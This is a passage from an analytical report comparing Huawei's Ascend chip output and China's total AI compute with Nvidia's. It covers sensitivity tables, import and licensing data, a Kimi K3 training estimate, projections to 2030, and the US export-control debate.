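Reasonable values are 0.4 for a country whose labs mostly train models with public software, 1.4 for one whose labs mostly serve models with expertly tuned software, and 0.8 for a mixture. For relative uptime, values of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 cover the evidence. If Nvidia clusters are productive 90% of the time, as Meta's was, a relative uptime of 0.6 means Ascend clusters are productive 54% of the time, near the middle of Cunningham's range of 40% to 75%.

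With a starting figure of 880,000, the low values give about 210,000 H100-equivalents, the central values 630,000 and the high values 1.23 million. Nvidia then leads by a factor of 109, 36 or 19, respectively. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their central values.

| Change | Huawei's delivered output | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 630,000 | 36 |
| Relative utilization of 0.4 | 320,000 | 73 |
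| Relative utilization of 1.4 | 1,110,000 | 21 |
| Relative uptime of 0.6 | 420,000 | 54 |
| Relative uptime of 1.0 | 700,000 | 33 |
| 890,000 chips, the cautious count | 360,000 | 63 |
| 950s a fifth slower than announced | 560,000 | 41 |
| No Rubins in Nvidia's output | 630,000 | 21 |

Relative utilization affects the estimate most, changing it by a factor of 3.5 across its range. It is also the input that Huawei's customers can improve without new chips. The number of chips gets much more public attention, but raising it from 890,000 to 1.5 million changes the estimate by a factor of less than two.

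No plausible combination of the estimates brings Huawei's output level with Nvidia's. With both high values and no Rubin chips, Nvidia's output is still 11 times Huawei's. The high utilization figure comes from a comparison with the B200, and nobody has published a similar comparison for Rubin.

### Output, installed stock and usable stock

Yearly output determines how fast China's compute grows, but a lab can only use chips that are installed, including those from earlier years.

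SemiAnalysis's shipment figures come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 550,000 for 2025. If chips take three months to enter service, those made in 2026 add about 500,000 by the end of December, bringing the installed stock to about 1.2 million. Blablová and Rahman give a figure of 200,000 910Bs for 2024, fewer than half of SemiAnalysis's count, which would lower the stock to about 1.1 million.

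With the central values for utilization and uptime, the usable stock is about 900,000 H100-equivalents. No single developer can use all of this national total, so the largest training run China could attempt on Ascend depends more on the biggest single cluster. Meituan's 50,000-chip cluster equals 19,000 H100s if the chips are 910B2s. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs would equal about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the installed stock.

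### Other Chinese chips

Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, according to Cunningham. Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025, and Biren has disclosed more than 10,000 deployed GPUs. If these chips are about as fast as a 910B, they add nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents.

In newer figures from the market research firm IDC, Nvidia had 34% of China's market for data-centre accelerators in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) adds that 1.016 million non-GPU accelerators were sold, more than the number of GPUs.

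If the market shares count units rather than revenue, GPUs must make up at least 34% of all units, which is Nvidia's share, but total fewer than 1.016 million. That puts the whole market at between 1.54 and 2.03 million units in six months, and Huawei's part at between 430,000 and 570,000. Huawei's part would be high if the company makes only 890,000 chips in the year, which favours the upper part of the production range. But IDC's count may include small inference cards and chips made in 2025.

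Suppliers other than Nvidia and Huawei would have sold 590,000 to 770,000 chips in half a year. If each chip were as fast as a 910B, they would equal 220,000 to 290,000 H100s. Different makers' chips use different software and networks, so a developer can't easily combine them for one training run. They are more useful for inference, fine-tuning and small experiments, which frees Ascend clusters for larger jobs.

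### Imported Nvidia chips

Blablová and Rahman estimate that about a million Nvidia GPUs legally reached China in 2024, most of them H20s and H800s. A million H20s equal 150,000 H100s in arithmetic but 1.2 million in memory bandwidth, slightly more than Huawei's whole output for 2026. China's stock therefore looks much larger in H100 equivalents for serving chatbots than for training models.

The H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as the H100. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, began reviewing H200 sales to China case by case. Its default had been to refuse them, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

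Companies applied for US licences to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and received approval for 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals to the six months from December 2025 to May 2026. If all the chips had been H200s and had arrived, they would have matched Huawei's entire paper output for 2026.

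Few of the licensed chips reached China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August and noted that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). At an assumed $25,000 to $35,000 each, that is about 70,000 to 100,000 chips. Counting licences instead of deliveries would overstate this source of compute about tenfold.

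Almost no H200s had arrived by July, so they also can't explain Nvidia's 34% share in the first half of the year. IDC must have counted mostly other Nvidia products. If those were about as powerful as the H20, the 520,000 to 690,000 units that the market share implies add 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Blablová and Rahman put them in the tens of thousands in 2025. The total in H100-equivalents depends on which chips were smuggled, since a B200 counts for more than twice as much as an H100.

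| Compute in China | H100-equivalents | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend chips in service at the end of 2026 | about 1,200,000 | Production and delays |
| Other Chinese chips, 2025 and early 2026 | 300,000–370,000 | Speed per chip |
| Nvidia chips delivered legally in 2024 | 150,000–240,000 | Share of H800s, here up to a tenth |
| Nvidia chips sold in early 2026 | 80,000–100,000 | Models, and what IDC's shares measure |
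| Licensed H200s | 70,000–100,000 | Price, and how many are in the mainland |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 20,000–200,000 | Number and model |

These rows add up to about 2 million. The real stock is larger, because the table omits Nvidia chips from before 2024 and from most of 2025, as well as recent deliveries of other Chinese chips. In 2026, Nvidia makes an average of about 2 million H100-equivalents a month.

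### Rented capacity abroad

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad, which may be their largest source of compute. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that critics trace up to 20% of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China. The investment bank Jefferies expects new US rules on such rentals to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year.

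At $40,000 per B300, that revenue would buy 1.1 to 1.6 million chips, or 2.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, about three to four times Huawei's output in 2026. This is an upper estimate, because part of the money pays for networks and other equipment, and the rules also affect non-Chinese customers.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the rules, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China. That is the combined TPP of about 760 H100s or 220 B300s, so three racks of B300s come close to the limit. Linked data centres count as one, so operators can't stay below the limit by splitting a large cluster between buildings.

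The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some US-owned buyers. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Much of their capacity may therefore still be available to those companies in December 2026, and a forecast for 2027 needs one case with it and one without it.

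### How the published positions fit together

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. The median case puts Huawei's output at under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027. An aggressive case, with 2 million Ascend chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, raises those shares to 4% and 2%.

Some of McGuire's inputs now look too low. In the aggressive case, McGuire assumed 800,000 chips in 2025 and called this double the highest public estimates, but Epoch AI now uses that number as its ordinary estimate. McGuire also says SemiAnalysis forecast only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. SemiAnalysis's own total for that year was 805,000, and the lower number resembles its 2026 forecast for production with Chinese memory alone.

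McGuire compares chips by TPP, which also slightly favours Nvidia because it counts Nvidia's fast FP4 arithmetic. Measured in FP8, Huawei's 2026 output in the aggressive case is about 5% of Nvidia's instead of 4%. Together, these corrections change the size of the gap but not McGuire's main conclusion, since 5% is still a very small share.

SemiAnalysis's praise for Huawei applies to individual systems rather than total compute. The 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would fill about 1,120 CloudMatrix systems, with the same combined peak BF16 compute as about 1,870 GB200 NVL72 racks. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would fill about 82,000 of those racks. Huawei can therefore sell a system that outperforms Nvidia's while producing a small fraction of Nvidia's total compute.

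Huawei's claim to outsell Nvidia covers only the Chinese market. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, the Huawei executive whose keynote introduced the 950, made the claim at the end of September, citing Huawei's own data. Huawei conceded that reliable figures for Nvidia's share are hard to find. IDC still had Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, but Huawei could have overtaken it since. Huawei's expected $12 billion for 2026 averages $3 billion a quarter, more than the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in its third quarter. Those shipments have now ended, so Huawei's lead in legal sales should widen.

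Huawei can be the largest seller in China while making 4% as much compute as Nvidia makes worldwide, because Nvidia has nearly left the Chinese market. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for that quarter.

### Could Ascend chips train Kimi K3?

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how much compute a strong model needs. It has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token. It ranked fourth of 580 models on a benchmark index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Newer US models have since raised the top scores.

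Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could pre-train a model of this size in about 49 days. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham borrows the 35 trillion tokens of Meituan's LongCat-2.0:

**6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations**

Cunningham's total is slightly higher, at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each chip must average about 113 TFLOP/s around the clock to finish that in 49 days. A BF16 peak of 500 TFLOP/s, an MFU of 30% and productive time of 75% multiply to that rate, so the estimate probably assumes these values. The table keeps the chip count at 50,000 and varies the rest.

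| Assumption | Days |
|---|---|
| 30% MFU, 75% productive | 49 |
| 45% MFU, 75% productive | 33 |
| 30% MFU, 40% productive | 93 |
| 19% MFU, 40% productive | 146 |
| 30% MFU, 75% productive, peak of 432 TFLOP/s | 57 |
| 30% MFU, 75% productive, twice as many tokens | 99 |

Cunningham's full range is 33 to 146 days. The lower end requires a higher MFU than any reported for a large mixture-of-experts run on Ascend. The 49-day figure is also fairly optimistic, because it uses 75% for productive time, the top of Cunningham's range. Two to three months is a safer expectation, and training on more text would take longer. Using FP8 could shorten training on the 950DT, but no published run shows by how much.

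Cunningham estimates that the same job would take around five days on 50,000 GB300s, which would require about 1,100 TFLOP/s from each GPU after downtime. At the speed projected earlier from DeepSeek-V3's training, with 90% productive time, it would take about eight days.

China should have enough chips for one such run. It would occupy 16% of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, or 63% of the 80,000 in the cautious estimate. But according to Cunningham, the final run may be a fifth or less of the computing a new model needs. The rest goes on tests with smaller models beforehand and post-training afterwards. If the final run is a fifth, the whole programme would occupy 50,000 chips for about 245 days.

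Training on 50,000 of those chips for 49 days would mean giving up 6.9 billion yuan, or about $1 billion, in revenue. This assumes that each chip could otherwise earn the 117.9 yuan an hour that DeepSeek reports for a 950DT, and that there would be enough customers to keep them all busy.

Cunningham estimates demand for DeepSeek's models at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, excluding its free chat service, and estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips running mostly V4 Flash could process 11 to 17 trillion. That many chips could serve DeepSeek's customers and do some post-training, but would leave little capacity for a large pre-training run. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

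### Projections to 2028 and 2030

The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI's forecast for later years starts from Chinese memory alone.

| Scenario | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, chips with Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 0.5% |
| 2028, chips with Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11 million | 11% |
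| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Huawei's share grows slowly because Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per gigabyte widens as its lead in memory shrinks. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese factories and 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times but the gap in arithmetic per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, which leaves a combined gap of about 100 times. Extra memory therefore helps Huawei less if its chips don't also get faster. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

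The 2028 baseline leaves out chips like the 950PR, which may not need HBM. In 2026, the 950PR alone supplies about three times as much arithmetic as all the chips with Chinese HBM. A million similar chips with the FP8 speed planned for the 960 would double Huawei's output in 2028. Epoch AI sees no sign of such chips in Huawei's roadmap, and they would mainly suit prefill. However, a memory shortage could lead Huawei to change its plan.

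The case with smuggled memory is deliberately extreme. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and more than $120 billion at $45, which may be closer to smugglers' prices.

For 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, which is about 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with 384 GB of memory and eight times the FP4 speed of the 950. Huawei hasn't published specifications for that chip. If it had the same memory but half the speed, the compute estimate would be half as large.

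Somala and Bye (2026) still expect Huawei to be about four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total compute until 2030, despite Huawei's faster roadmap. They report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Epoch AI's summary from a week after the announcement, that Huawei now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations. If that refers to FP4, the 970 would reach about 14,000 TFLOP/s in 2028, slightly more than Nvidia's B300 from 2025. Much of the improvement comes from shorter number formats, so a total based on FP8 may not fully reflect it.

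### The export-control debate

Supporters of export controls use these figures to argue that the controls work. McGuire considers computing power the one part of AI in which the US has a clear advantage over China. The restrictions on memory limit how many chips Huawei can make, and those on manufacturing equipment limit how good each chip is.

In the 2026 figures, chips with foreign HBM supply about 42% of Huawei's arithmetic capacity. Most of that memory comes from a stockpile that Huawei can't legally replace under the memory controls.

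McGuire's best argument is that relaxing US export rules can add substantially to China's compute. Exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could produce itself in any year until at least 2028. Those chips would have added to Huawei's output without replacing it, because Huawei already sells everything it can make. The licences granted by May, for about 880,000 chips, could have added as much compute in 2026 as Ascend did.

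McGuire also treats the 60% figure for the 910C as evidence about training, although it covers only inference. The argument about quantity doesn't depend on that figure.

Opponents of the controls say they gave Huawei its market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors had become "giants", according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Each company forced to buy Ascend chips also pays for Huawei's next design and helps improve its software. On this view, a 26-fold gap in 2026 is a poor measure of success if the controls create a stronger rival by 2035.

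Chinese officials seem to agree with Huang that imports would weaken China's chip industry in the long run, which gives his argument some support. China refused most H200 deliveries even though its companies were short of chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the government would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones. But this evidence doesn't refute McGuire, because imported chips can add to China's compute this year and still reduce Huawei's sales several years later.

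The second argument against the controls is that a large gap in compute hasn't produced an equally large gap in models. Kimi K3 ranked close to the best US models after training with an estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of the threshold the US government once used for reporting large training runs. Cunningham concludes that controls may increasingly affect how Chinese companies design their models rather than whether they can build them.

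That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models may have depended heavily on US chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centres abroad. Their success may therefore reflect gaps in the export controls as much as Chinese efficiency.

The November rule will help distinguish between the two explanations. If BIS enforces it and refuses most licences, Chinese companies could lose access to more compute than Huawei makes in a year. Their next models would then depend much more on Ascend chips and on how well their engineers can use them.
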